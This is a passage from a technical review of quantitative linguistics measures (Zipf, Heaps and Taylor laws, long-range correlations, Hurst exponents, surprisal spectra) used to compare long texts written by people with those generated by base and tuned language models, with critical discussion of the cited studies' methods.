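A larger exponent means the effective number of blocks grows faster as blocks get longer, so the text reuses long passages less. Tanaka-Ishii associates the logarithmic form with stronger reuse of earlier material.

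This $\beta$ differs from the exponent in Hilberg's hypothesis because it comes from Rényi entropies and the fit has no separate linear part. The fit omits that part because it is hard to distinguish from the remainder at these lengths. A change in the entropy rate can therefore look like a change in memory. For example, if entropy is $0.5m+3\sqrt m$ bits, a power law fitted near $m=25$ has an exponent of about 0.73. Doubling the linear term to $m$ raises the exponent to 0.81, although the $3\sqrt m$ term is unchanged.

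### Stories by four GPT models

Tanaka-Ishii prompted GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 to write stories of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts, and collected 100 stories from each. Their lengths varied greatly between models. For each model, the human sample was 100 texts of matching length from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. The table gives average exponents at order 2, with the model's value before the human one.

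| Model | Average length of its stories (characters) | $\beta$, model / human | $\gamma$, model / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 / 0.414 | 0.773 / 0.804 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 111,000 | 0.424 / 0.406 | 0.894 / 0.848 |
| GPT-5-mini | 347,000 | 0.505 / 0.396 | 1.031 / 0.892 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 / 0.371 | 1.043 / 0.882 |

The human averages changed much less than the model averages. The newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, both had clearly higher exponents than human text, so their stories reused long passages less than the books did. Tanaka-Ishii describes the exponents as rising steadily from model to model. The exponent $\gamma$ did so at all three orders, but $\beta$ at order 2 was slightly lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-5-mini.

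The human averages for $\gamma$ are less stable than the paper suggests. Its stability test compared only the two longest human samples and found no significant difference, but the reported means and standard deviations imply that $\gamma$ was about four standard errors higher in the longest sample than in the shortest. At order 4, $\gamma$ rose from 0.669 to 0.818 in human text, and from 0.703 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.944 for GPT-5, so increasing length might explain more than half of the models' rise at that order. Comparing model and human text of matched length is safer, and the gap still widens, from 0.034 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.126 for GPT-5.

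Individual books also vary widely in $\gamma$. At order 2, the gap between GPT-5 and human text is a little more than one standard deviation of the human values, and many books therefore overlap with GPT-5's stories. The stories vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.048 against 0.142 for the books. That could be a sign that GPT-5's samples are similar to each other, but the books had many authors and possibly several languages, while the stories all came from one model and one prompt.

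Neither growth law clearly fits better. At order 2, the logarithmic form fitted better for 66 of the 100 longest human texts and for 60 of GPT-5's stories. The exponents rose similarly in essays and scientific texts by the same models, but were lower for the scientific texts. The essay and scientific tests had no human texts for comparison.

### The longest repeated passage

An older approach uses only the length of the longest passage that appears at least twice. In "banana" this passage is "ana", whose two appearances overlap. For $n$ independent random symbols, the length grows in proportion to $\log n$. In an earlier study of 35 texts in English, French and German, Dębowski found growth closer to $(\log n)^3$.

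He later proved that such fast growth requires a certain conditional Rényi entropy rate to be zero but allows a positive Shannon entropy rate. A few long, highly predictable passages can dominate the repeats while the rest of the text remains unpredictable. Repeated passages therefore cannot settle Hilberg's original claim.

Tanaka-Ishii fitted the length of the longest repeat with $(\log_2n)^\eta$. The average $\eta$ was 3.82 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 2.86 for human text of the same length, which indicates many long repeats in the GPT-3.5-turbo text. For GPT-5 it was 2.09, against 2.45 for human text, which Tanaka-Ishii considers comparable.

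A lower $\eta$ also means less long repetition, so GPT-5 falls on the same side of human text by this measure as it does with the full set of repeats. The gap in $\eta$ is about 2.5 standard errors but only 0.3 standard deviations of the human values, so $\eta$ separates the two groups much less clearly. It is also unstable because it depends on very few passages, and the fit failed for 7 of the 100 human texts matched to GPT-5. In the complete works of Shakespeare, repeats extend to about 350 characters, although the measured entropy has almost stopped growing by about 50.

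### Whether post-training caused the difference

These results are good evidence that long stories from recent tuned models differ from Project Gutenberg books in how they reuse passages. They do not show that post-training caused the difference, because the experiment included no base models. Tanaka-Ishii suggests two possible causes, training to predict the next token and limited use of context, and both would affect base models too.

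The cause of the rise from one GPT model to the next is also unclear. Tanaka-Ishii associates it with model size, but the models also differ in generation, training data and post-training. Their stories differ in length by a factor of 17, and matching each model's stories to books of similar length controls for this only if length affects human and model text in the same way.

The way a long text is generated could also affect how much it repeats. A model that writes a story in 20 parts might begin each part with a recap, which adds repeats, or introduce new characters and places each time, which reduces them. Different models may handle the same instruction differently. The choice of human text matters too, since a modern novel might reuse phrases less than an old one.

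Even a clear effect of post-training on these exponents would concern only within-text variation, because Tanaka-Ishii analysed each story separately.

Repeating the experiment with a base model and its own tuned version would remove most of these differences. But the base model would have to write hundreds of thousands of characters, and Tanaka-Ishii excluded GPT-1 and GPT-2 because they could not reliably produce long enough texts. If a newer base model began repeating itself or writing nonsense, the exponents would partly measure that failure.

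## Word frequencies, vocabulary growth and correlations between distant words

Counts of repeated passages miss much of what connects the parts of a long text, because a novel can return to the same subject every few pages without repeating a sentence. Quantitative linguistics offers four measures that are based on single words and, like those counts, can be computed from the text alone. Zipf's law and Heaps' law concern how often a text uses each word and how many different words it uses, while Taylor's law and the decay of correlations concern where those words occur.

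### Zipf's law and Heaps' law

Rank the words of a text by frequency, so that the commonest word has rank 1. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the word at rank $r$ is roughly

$$f(r)\propto r^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx1.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. On logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, which researchers usually fit by least squares and sometimes by maximum likelihood. In large collections the line bends, because $\alpha$ is near 1 for common words and larger for rare words. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens Across Architectures* (2026) gives a second form of the law, which describes how many words have each frequency. The exponent in this form is $1+1/\alpha$, or about 2 when $\alpha$ is near 1, so published exponents of 1 and 2 can describe the same text.

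Heaps' law describes how the number of different words, $V$, grows with the length of the text, $n$:

$$V(n)\propto n^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

Researchers count the vocabulary at increasing text lengths and fit $\beta$ by least squares. For human text, $\beta$ is usually between about 0.5 and 0.8. In *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017) found 0.77 for the complete works of Shakespeare, so doubling the text multiplies its vocabulary by about 1.7.

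Random typing also produces Zipf's law. Suppose a monkey hits 26 letters and a space bar with equal probability. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times less likely, and there are 26 times as many words of the new length. Rank therefore grows by a factor of 26 while frequency falls by a factor of 27, which gives

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln27}{\ln26}\approx1.01.$$

A match with Zipf's law is therefore very weak evidence that a model writes like a person. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that any model trained on real text will show Zipf-like token frequencies, regardless of its competence. Heaps' law does rule out random typing, which produces a vocabulary that grows almost in proportion to the length of the text.

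### Taylor's law

Words about a subject come in bursts. To measure this, Kobayashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Taylor's Law for Human Linguistic Sequences*, cut a text into segments of 5,620 words and count each word in every segment. Each word then has a mean count $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Taylor's law is the relation

$$\sigma\propto\mu^{\zeta},$$

and they fit $\zeta$ by least squares on logarithmic axes, with one point for each different word.

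If a writer drew every word independently, a word with probability $p$ would have a mean count of $lp$ in a segment of $l$ words, and a variance of $lp(1-p)$. For most words $p$ is tiny, so the variance nearly equals the mean and $\zeta$ is 0.5. At the other extreme, if the counts of all words rose and fell together in fixed proportions, the standard deviation would be proportional to the mean and $\zeta$ would be 1.

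The exponents of more than 1,100 long texts in 14 languages clustered around 0.58, and none was as low as 0.5. Computer programs, which reuse fixed patterns, averaged 0.79. In *Moby-Dick*, "whale" and "captain" were among the words whose counts varied most relative to their frequency, while "to" and "that" were among those that varied least.

The exponent $\zeta$ rises with segment length. In very short segments a word appears once or not at all, which forces $\zeta$ towards 0.5 for any text. With the segment length fixed, $\zeta$ falls slightly as the whole text grows.

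### Correlation and mutual information at a distance

The last measure asks how much a word reveals about another word $s$ positions later. For a sequence of $N$ numbers $r_i$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the autocorrelation is

$$C(s)=\frac{1}{(N-s)\,v}\sum_{i=1}^{N-s}(r_i-m)(r_{i+s}-m).$$

Researchers measure how fast $C(s)$ falls, usually by fitting both a power law, $s^{-\gamma}$, and an exponential, then comparing the errors. The sticky source, which repeats its last symbol 90 per cent of the time, has a correlation of $0.8^s$, which is 0.11 at a distance of 10 and practically zero at 100. A power law with $\gamma=0.5$ gives 0.32 and 0.10 at the same distances.

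The formula applies to numbers, so Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii mark the rarest sixteenth of the words in a text and use the intervals between them. The correlation between these intervals decayed slowly, as a power law, up to a distance of about 1,000 for Shakespeare and about 100 for the *Wall Street Journal*, a collection of short articles.

Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov (2023), in *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models*, replace each word with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then average the similarity between words at each distance. They tested seven long literary and philosophical works in several languages, and a power law fitted the decay in similarity better than an exponential in all but one case. The exponent depends strongly on the settings. It was about 0.72 for *Don Quixote* in English after smoothing over windows of 200 words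 and fitting distances from 200 to 4,000 words, while unsmoothed English texts averaged closer to 0.2.

Mutual information needs no conversion. It compares how often the symbols $a$ and $b$ occur $s$ positions apart with how often they would if they were independent:

$$I(s)=\sum_{a,b}P_s(a,b)\log\frac{P_s(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}.$$

Undersampling makes the estimate of mutual information too high here. A vocabulary of 1,000 equally common words has a million possible pairs. If the words were independent, the true mutual information would be zero, but the estimate from a text of 10 million words would be about 0.05 nats at every distance. Real vocabularies are far larger, and their rare words make the problem worse.

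This may be why researchers disagree about the decay. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii found that the mutual information between characters in Shakespeare and the *Wall Street Journal* fell exponentially and levelled off after about 10 characters, and they doubt that ordinary text follows a power law. Scheibner and colleagues found a decay close to a power law for characters in a large collection of web text. For Wikipedia, they found lower mutual information and a sharper drop beyond about 1,000 characters. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) avoids most of the undersampling by replacing words with their parts of speech, and finds that a power law fits better than an exponential.

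$I(s)$ is the information between two single symbols. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from the information between two whole neighbouring passages, which is the quantity in Hilberg's hypothesis.

### What survives shuffling

Shuffling the words of a text keeps their frequencies, so it separates the measures that depend on word order from those that do not.

| Measure | Usual result for human text | After shuffling the words |
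|---|---|---|
| Zipf's law | $\alpha$ near 1 for common words | Unchanged |
| Heaps' law | $\beta$ from about 0.5 to 0.8 | Nearly unchanged |
| Taylor's law | $\zeta$ near 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Autocorrelation | Slow decay, often close to a power law | Near zero at every distance |

Only Taylor's law and the correlations carry information about long-range order. A model could match human text perfectly on the first two laws while writing words in a meaningless order.

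### Early tests of language models

In 2017, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii trained an LSTM, a type of network common before the transformer, to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, then used it to generate 2 million characters. The output followed Zipf's law and Heaps' law closely, though its Heaps exponent was slightly higher than the original's. But the autocorrelation of its rare words was near zero at every distance.

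Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained an LSTM on 24 million characters of Dickens and generated text at temperatures from 0.1 to 3.0. The generated text's Zipf and Heaps exponents matched those of Dickens at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9. To measure long-range correlations, they replaced each character with its frequency rank, kept a running total of the deviations from the average rank, and measured how much this total fluctuated around a straight line in windows of different lengths. This method works on any sequence of numbers, including surprisals. At temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0, the fluctuations in the LSTM's text grew with window length about as fast as those in Dickens. In text from simpler models, which used at most the previous 12 characters, the fluctuations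 grew as they do in shuffled Dickens.

The two results are compatible because they concern different features of the text. Lippi and colleagues kept punctuation and capital letters, so a realistic alternation between dialogue and narration might produce long fluctuations even if the network never returned to a rare word. They also had several times as much training text. Their method is weaker at low temperatures, where some outputs appeared to have strong long-range correlations only because they repeated the same text in a loop.

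*Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2018) compared many kinds of language model, using a million words generated from each. Every model passed the tests of Zipf's and Heaps' laws. Text from models that predict each word from the previous two or four had a Taylor exponent of 0.50, the same as shuffled text. Text from neural models trained on Wikipedia articles had exponents of 0.52 to 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the articles themselves.

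Better prediction did not always bring a more human-like Taylor exponent. One change to a network's design lowered its perplexity from 64.3 to 62.4, but its exponent fell from 0.58 to 0.54, further from the human value. Strong long-range correlation can also be misleading, as shown by a process devised by Herbert Simon in which each new word is either invented or copied from a random earlier position. Its text had stronger long-range correlation than the Wikipedia articles, but a Taylor exponent of only 0.50. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) later found that how well generated text matches human word statistics varies widely with the architecture and the sampling method.

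Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov applied the correlation test to GPT-2 and to S4, which has a different architecture. Correlations in the generated texts were larger than in books and decayed much more slowly, with exponents of 0.027 for GPT-2 and 0.045 for S4, compared with the usual value of about 0.2. For S4, an exponential fitted better than a power law. One would expect slow decay from a text that stays on one subject or is repetitive, so stronger correlations do not mean better organisation. The comparison used only one text of about 10,000 words from each model.

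### Common and rare words in recent model text

Newer studies mostly test tuned models. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct rewrite eight collections of human text, including forum answers, web pages and scientific papers, while keeping the meaning. A ninth collection, HC3, contains answers that people and ChatGPT wrote separately to the same questions. The researchers fitted one Zipf slope to the 2,000 most common words and another to the rest. The table shows five of the nine collections.

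| Collection | Common words, human → model | Rare words, human → model |
|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE (forum answers) | 1.064 → 0.952 | 1.648 → 1.851 |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 0.887 → 0.845 | 1.653 → 1.772 |
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 0.908 → 0.889 | 1.453 → 1.497 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 0.885 → 0.887 | 1.727 → 1.793 |
| HC3 (answers to questions) | 1.022 → 1.014 | 1.700 → 1.789 |

The slope for common words was flatter in model text in eight of the nine collections, which means the models used common words more evenly. The slope for rare words was steeper in all nine. In ANTIQUE, word frequency falls by a factor of about 44 between ranks 2,000 and 20,000 in the human answers and about 71 in the rewritten ones. The steeper slope for rare words also appeared at three temperatures and with two other tuned models.

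Differences in length do not explain the largest gap, because the rewritten ANTIQUE answers were almost as long as the originals. Rewriting might explain part of the change in common words, since rephrasing a text requires finding synonyms. In HC3, where ChatGPT wrote its own answers, the slope for common words changed by less than 0.01. The result for rare words is therefore more reliable than the result for common words.

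Huang and colleagues attribute the flatter slope to RLHF, which they think rewards clear and explicit wording, and the steeper one to networks learning rare words poorly. They tested only tuned models, so the RLHF explanation remains a guess. If poor learning of rare words causes the steeper slope, base models should have it too.

A single slope can hide this pattern because the two changes partly cancel. That may be why *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws* (2024) found Zipf exponents that differed by less than 0.03 between model and human text on its paired datasets.

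Results depend on the fitting method even when the texts are the same. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) also analysed HC3, using a single maximum-likelihood fit. It reports Zipf exponents of 1.741 for ChatGPT and 1.681 for people, and Heaps exponents of 0.522 for ChatGPT and 0.539 for people. These Zipf exponents cannot describe the common words, because an exponent of 1.74 would make the most common word about half of the text, whereas "the" makes up only a few per cent of English. They may belong to the other form of the law, whose usual exponent is 2. If so, they correspond to rank exponents of about 1.35 for ChatGPT and 1.47 for people, and ChatGPT's curve is flatter.

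### Slopes for longer sequences of words

Zipf's law also holds roughly for sequences of several words, with smaller exponents. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared about 8 million words written by various models with 8 million written by people. The table gives the size of each slope, first with all sequences and then without those that occur only once.

| Words in sequence | Human, all | Model, all | Human, repeated only | Model, repeated only |
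|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.592 | 1.970 | 1.617 | 1.810 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.965 | 0.954 | 1.051 |
| 3 | 0.393 | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.764 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.376 | 0.497 | 0.624 |

The slopes are steeper for the model text than for the human text in every case, and about twice as steep for four-word sequences. Stock phrases account for some of the difference. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text.

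Leaving out sequences that occur once and changing the sample size both affect the slope more than whether a model or a person wrote the text. Leaving out those sequences raises the slope for four-word sequences in human text from 0.178 to 0.497, a larger change than the 0.198 gap between human and model text. Sample size has a similar effect on the slope for single words. An excerpt of about 30,000 words from *The Education of Henry Adams* had a slope of 1.016, compared with 1.592 for the large human collection.

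The large collections also mix repetition within texts with repetition between them. Massaro's comparison of two memoirs avoids this. In a book written by ChatGPT, 76 per cent of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 99 per cent in a passage of similar length by Adams. The difference is large, but the comparison covers only two books, published about a century apart.

A shallower Zipf slope can mean that a model uses many words evenly, as Massaro assumes, or that it has lost its rare words and uses the remaining ones evenly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that when Llama 2 was trained repeatedly on model output, its Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 over ten generations, while the number of different words it used halved, from 28,412 to 14,209. Reporting vocabulary size alongside the exponent shows which has happened.

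### Temperature and the states of generated text

Temperature changes these statistics so much that some researchers compare its effect to melting. In *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) had two small models continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* without truncation. He generated ten long texts at each of several temperatures spaced 0.3 apart and computed the correlations between word meanings.

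At low temperatures the texts got stuck in loops, and their correlations rose and fell at regular intervals. This periodic state ended at a temperature of about 0.8 in both models. At high temperatures the texts became gibberish and their correlations decayed exponentially, a state Mikhaylovskiy calls amorphous. In between, from about 0.7 to 1.0, he found that correlations decayed as a power law over distances of up to about 2,000 words. He calls this state critical, after the point at which a material changes phase.

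The evidence for the critical state is the weakest. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the power law fitted reliably better than the exponential at temperature 0.7 over distances of up to 600 words. At higher temperatures, the two fitted about equally well. Over distances of up to 6,000 words, the power law had no clear advantage at any temperature.

Researchers disagree about whether these changes are true phase transitions. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) reports a qualitative change in correlations near a temperature of 1 and argues that natural language is close to the critical point. But *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) finds one of its apparent transitions even in a model that picks each word independently according to its overall frequency, and calls it a crossover instead.

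Power laws also need no special temperature. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, generated text from artificial grammars that build sentences as branching trees. Mutual information followed a power law at every temperature they tested. In such a tree, the path between two words grows only with the logarithm of their distance $d$ in the text, so a correlation that decays exponentially along the path becomes

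$$e^{-k\ln d}=d^{-k}.$$

This shows that hierarchy is enough to produce a power law, though the power law in English may have another cause. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* measured correlations along real syntax trees and found that they did not decay exponentially.

### Base models and their tuned versions

No published study appears to compare a base model with its own tuned version on any of these four measures. Mikhaylovskiy comes closest, testing a base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a tuned one, Phi-3-Mini. If tuning acted like a lower temperature, a tuned model should need a higher temperature setting to escape its loops. Both models escaped at about the same setting, but they come from different families, and temperature steps of 0.3 would hide a moderate shift.

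*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) links the overuse of words such as "delve" to preference tuning, and suggests that models learned the tastes of the people who rated their answers. A Zipf curve would not show most of this overuse, because it does not record which word holds each rank. If a model swapped the frequencies of "delve" and "explore", its curve would stay the same.

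Taylor's law and the correlations are better suited to detecting a change in long-range organisation, but they require long texts. Most answers from a tuned model are shorter than one of Kobayashi and Tanaka-Ishii's segments. Joining many answers provides enough words, but the prompts then create their own clusters. Suppose one answer in 100 is about whaling and contains "whale" ten times and "harpoon" twice, while the other answers contain neither word. If each answer is one segment, "whale" has five times the mean count of "harpoon" and five times the standard deviation, so these two words alone give a Taylor exponent of 1. Shuffling the words within each answer would not change this exponent.

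Rewriting human texts, as Huang and colleagues did, does not solve this problem, because a rewritten text keeps its source's order of topics. Kobayashi and Tanaka-Ishii found that a machine translation of *Les Misérables* had a Taylor exponent of 0.57, the same as the French original, even though the system had translated the book in pieces of 5,000 characters.

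## Long-range dependence in the sequence of surprisals

Testing for correlation between distant words requires turning the words into numbers, and the result depends heavily on how this is done. One way is to use a language model to assign each token a surprisal, so that a document of 1,000 tokens becomes a series of 1,000 numbers. The average of that series is the log loss, or cross-entropy, of earlier sections. The order of the numbers also carries information, such as whether hard-to-predict passages cluster together, and over what distance.

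Suppose two texts each contain 50 tokens with a surprisal of 1 bit and 50 with a surprisal of 5 bits. Both average 3 bits. In one text the two values alternate, and in the other all the 1-bit tokens come first. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns the values into −1 and +1. The running total of these numbers stays within 1 of zero in the alternating text, but in the other it falls to −50 before returning to zero.

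### The Hurst and Hölder exponents

The Hurst exponent, named after a hydrologist who studied the Nile, measures how far such a total wanders as the text gets longer. For a stretch of $n$ tokens, let $R(n)$ be the gap between the highest and lowest points of the running total, after removing the average, and let $\sigma(n)$ be the standard deviation of the surprisals. The exponent $H$ is the slope of a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes:

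$$\frac{R(n)}{\sigma(n)}\propto n^{H}.$$

Independent values give $H=0.5$ in the limit of long stretches, so a stretch ten times as long has a range about 3.2 times as wide. The range is 5 times as wide with $H=0.7$ and almost 10 times as wide with $H$ near 1. If the correlation between surprisals decays with distance $s$ as $s^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ below 1, then $H=1-\beta/2$.

The Hölder exponent, $S$, describes how the running total $X$ spreads out. A total is self-similar if stretching time by a factor $\tau$ has the same statistical effect as multiplying the total by $\tau^S$. To estimate $S$, researchers count how often the total ends up almost where it was $\tau$ tokens earlier:

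$$P\bigl(|X_{t+\tau}-X_t|\le\varepsilon\bigr)\propto\tau^{-S},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.005. Independent, normally distributed values give $S=0.5$.

*Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) estimated both exponents for human text, using Google's PaLM 2 to score the first 2,000 tokens of long documents from the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The median was 0.70 for $H$ and 0.59 for $S$. The table shows the estimates for some of the domains and includes a third exponent, $J$, which measures how fast the standard deviation of $X_{t+\tau}-X_t$ grows with $\tau$.

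| Domain | $H$ | $S$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Computer code | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The exercises are lists of unrelated questions, so the researchers expected no long-range dependence in them. Code has the highest $H$, which they attribute to its stricter structure.

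The estimate of $J$ casts doubt on the usual reading of $H$ as a sign of long memory. According to a formula in the same paper, when $H$ is above 0.5 the variance of the running total grows as $n^{2H}$, so $J$ should equal $H$. But the overall estimate of $J$ is 0.49, about what independent values would give, and $J$ is lower than $H$ by 0.19 to 0.30 in all eight domains tested. The estimates could be wrong in opposite directions, because short stretches tend to raise $H$, while setting each document's average to zero forces its total back to zero at the end, which lowers $J$. Shuffling the surprisals within each document and estimating $H$ again would show how much of the 0.70 comes from their order. Without that check, 0.70 is more useful as a benchmark for texts measured the same way than as proof of long memory.

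### Base and tuned models

*A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) applied these measures to more than 240,000 articles generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, in base and instruction-tuned versions, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Each article had a human-written counterpart from one of five domains: Wikipedia, news, scientific papers, patents and legislation. The base models only continued a short opening. The instruction-tuned models also wrote articles from six other kinds of prompt, ranging from a few keywords to long excerpts of the human article.

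The researchers dropped the first 64 tokens of each text, discarded any text with fewer than 400 tokens along with its counterpart, and cut the rest to 400. They then scored the texts with base models. They calculated each exponent over a whole collection of articles produced under the same settings, because a single short text gives a very noisy estimate.

At a temperature of 1, text from the two larger base models had about the same average surprisal as human text. Text from the tuned models had a lower average with the same temperature and short openings. A detector that relies on average surprisal could therefore catch text from tuned models but miss text from large base models.

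The exponents $H$ and $S$ were already higher in text from base models at temperature 1 than in human text, though larger models came closer to the human values. When base and tuned models continued the same openings, tuning raised $H$ only at temperatures below 1 and did not affect $S$. The excess in $S$ therefore seems to come from something other than post-training.

Averaged over all models, temperatures and prompts, the tuned models' text differed from human text far more in average surprisal than in $H$. The table shows these differences as percentages, converted from the published log-ratios on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.

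| Domain | Average surprisal | $H$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | −44% | +2% | +21% |
| Scientific papers | −46% | +7% | +18% |
| Patents | −41% | +4% | +17% |
| Legislation | −11% | −4% | +6% |
| Wikipedia | −37% | −1% | +6% |

In four of the five domains, the average difference in $H$ was smaller than or similar to its spread across settings. Tuned models clearly write more predictable text on average, but these results show little sign of a general change in the long-range dependence of their surprisals.

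#### Prompts, quality and spread

More detailed prompts did not always bring the generated text closer to the human values. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner had expected detail to help, reasoning that people decide what a text is about before they write it, whereas a model given only an opening has to infer the subject. For $S$, prompts containing a summary of the original article gave worse results than either less informative prompts (unordered keywords) or more informative ones (ordered excerpts). Asking the model to write an outline first brought the exponents closer to human values than simple continuation.

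The kind of prompt affected $H$ more than anything else the researchers varied. Knowing it removed 19.7 per cent of the uncertainty about $H$, compared with 7.2 per cent for the domain, 4.8 per cent for the generating model and 4.3 per cent for the temperature. Anyone who gives base models an opening to continue and tuned models an instruction could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of tuning.

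The researchers also had Gemini 1.0 Pro rate the quality of each article from 1 to 5. Articles with lower $H$ received better ratings on average, and $H$ predicted the ratings much better than $S$ or average surprisal did. Repetition probably accounts for part of this. In one collection with a high $H$ of 0.81, the base version of Mistral-7B continued a news story about Novak Djokovic, then repeated a sentence about his fine form until the text ended. Once a loop starts, surprisal drops and stays low, so the running total drifts steadily in one direction. The method therefore measures strong dependence, although the cause is a single change partway through the text. Gemini still gave that article 3 out of 5, so its ratings are fairly lenient.

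The exponents also fell in a narrow range for human text but varied widely for model text. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because human collections could differ only in domain and scoring model, while model collections also differed in generating model, temperature and prompt. Sampling every model under one fixed setting would show whether model text is really more variable.

#### What 400 tokens can show

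The largest distance in the fit was 320 tokens. A 400-token text has room for only one separate stretch of that length, so each article provides only one independent measurement at that scale. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner acknowledge that the short texts make their estimates less accurate, and describe the exponents as probes for comparing human and model text under identical conditions.

The short range of distances also raises the baseline above 0.5, the value that independent numbers give only over long stretches. For independent, normally distributed numbers at the eleven distances they used, the standard form of the rescaled-range method gives a slope of about 0.56. Human text in this study had an $H$ of about 0.65, so only part of its excess over 0.5 is evidence of dependence. The correct baseline may be slightly different because surprisals are not normally distributed.

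Dependence in English extends much further than the length of these texts. The 400 tokens cover at most about 2,000 characters, whereas Scheibner and colleagues still saw surprisal falling at 10,000 characters on web text. The exponents can therefore describe only how surprisals cluster within and between neighbouring paragraphs, and cannot be used to detect that a tuned model organises a chapter differently or forgets a character introduced ten pages earlier.

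#### Changing the scoring model

The choice of scoring model has a small but systematic effect on $H$. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues scored the same human documents with 12 models, $H$ ranged from 0.64 with the smallest to 0.69 with the largest version of PaLM 2. Models that predicted text better gave higher values, and the correlation between $H$ and average loss had a magnitude of 0.83. The range of 0.05, about 7 per cent, is as large as the biggest difference between tuned models and human text in the table above.

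Alabdulmohsin and Steiner report a smaller effect. Knowing the scoring model removed only 1.7 per cent of the uncertainty about $H$. But they sorted values of $H$ into bins 0.1 wide, which would hide many shifts of 0.05. A classifier could still identify the scoring model with 97 per cent accuracy from the exponents and the other recorded variables. Adding the identity of the model that wrote the text as an input did not improve this accuracy. They take this as a sign that models do not treat their own output differently, though the accuracy was already too high to improve much.

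### Spectra of surprisal

A Fourier transform splits the series into waves of different lengths:

$$F_k=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}x_t\,e^{-2\pi i k t/n}.$$

The power $|F_k|^2$ shows how much of the fluctuation repeats about every $n/k$ tokens. Slow changes, such as a move from an easy paragraph to a hard one, appear at low frequencies. For a series with long-range dependence, power at low frequencies scales as $f^{\,1-2H}$, where $f$ is the frequency. With $H=0.7$, a wave 200 tokens long has about 2.5 times the power of one 20 tokens long.

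*FACE* (2023) used these spectra to measure how much generated text differs from human text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) then used them in *Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages* to detect text from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first normalised each series, which removes differences in average surprisal and in the overall size of the fluctuations. In seven of nine comparisons, model text had more power at low frequencies than human text, as expected if it had a higher $H$. The exceptions were stories and news by GPT-4, so extra low-frequency power is not a reliable sign of a tuned model.

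Some of the difference may come from simple habits of format. On the biomedical questions that Xu and colleagues used, the models were much more likely than humans to begin their answers with "Yes" or "No", which none of the 450 human answers did. A fixed opening can change the spectrum of a short answer without changing its long-range structure.

*Evaluating Text Generation Quality Using Spectral Distances of Surprisal* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models have more human-like spectra. For English, its best distance measure ranked the sizes within a model family correctly in 40 per cent of cases, averaged over four scoring models. The paper gives 17 per cent as the rate for random guessing, but that is correct only for families with three sizes. Two of the four families, Llama 3 and Yi-1.5, had only two, so guessing would average about 33 per cent across the four.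 The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models have more human-like spectra. The study also cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because it used base models for news, stories and encyclopaedia articles, and tuned models for answering questions.

#### Regular rhythms

In *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language*, Ou, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for definite periods in single documents rather than comparing whole spectra. They shuffled each document's surprisals 100 times and recorded the strongest wave in each shuffled version. A wave in the original was a candidate if it was stronger than 90 per cent of these. They kept a candidate only if the correlation between surprisals also peaked at a distance of about one period.

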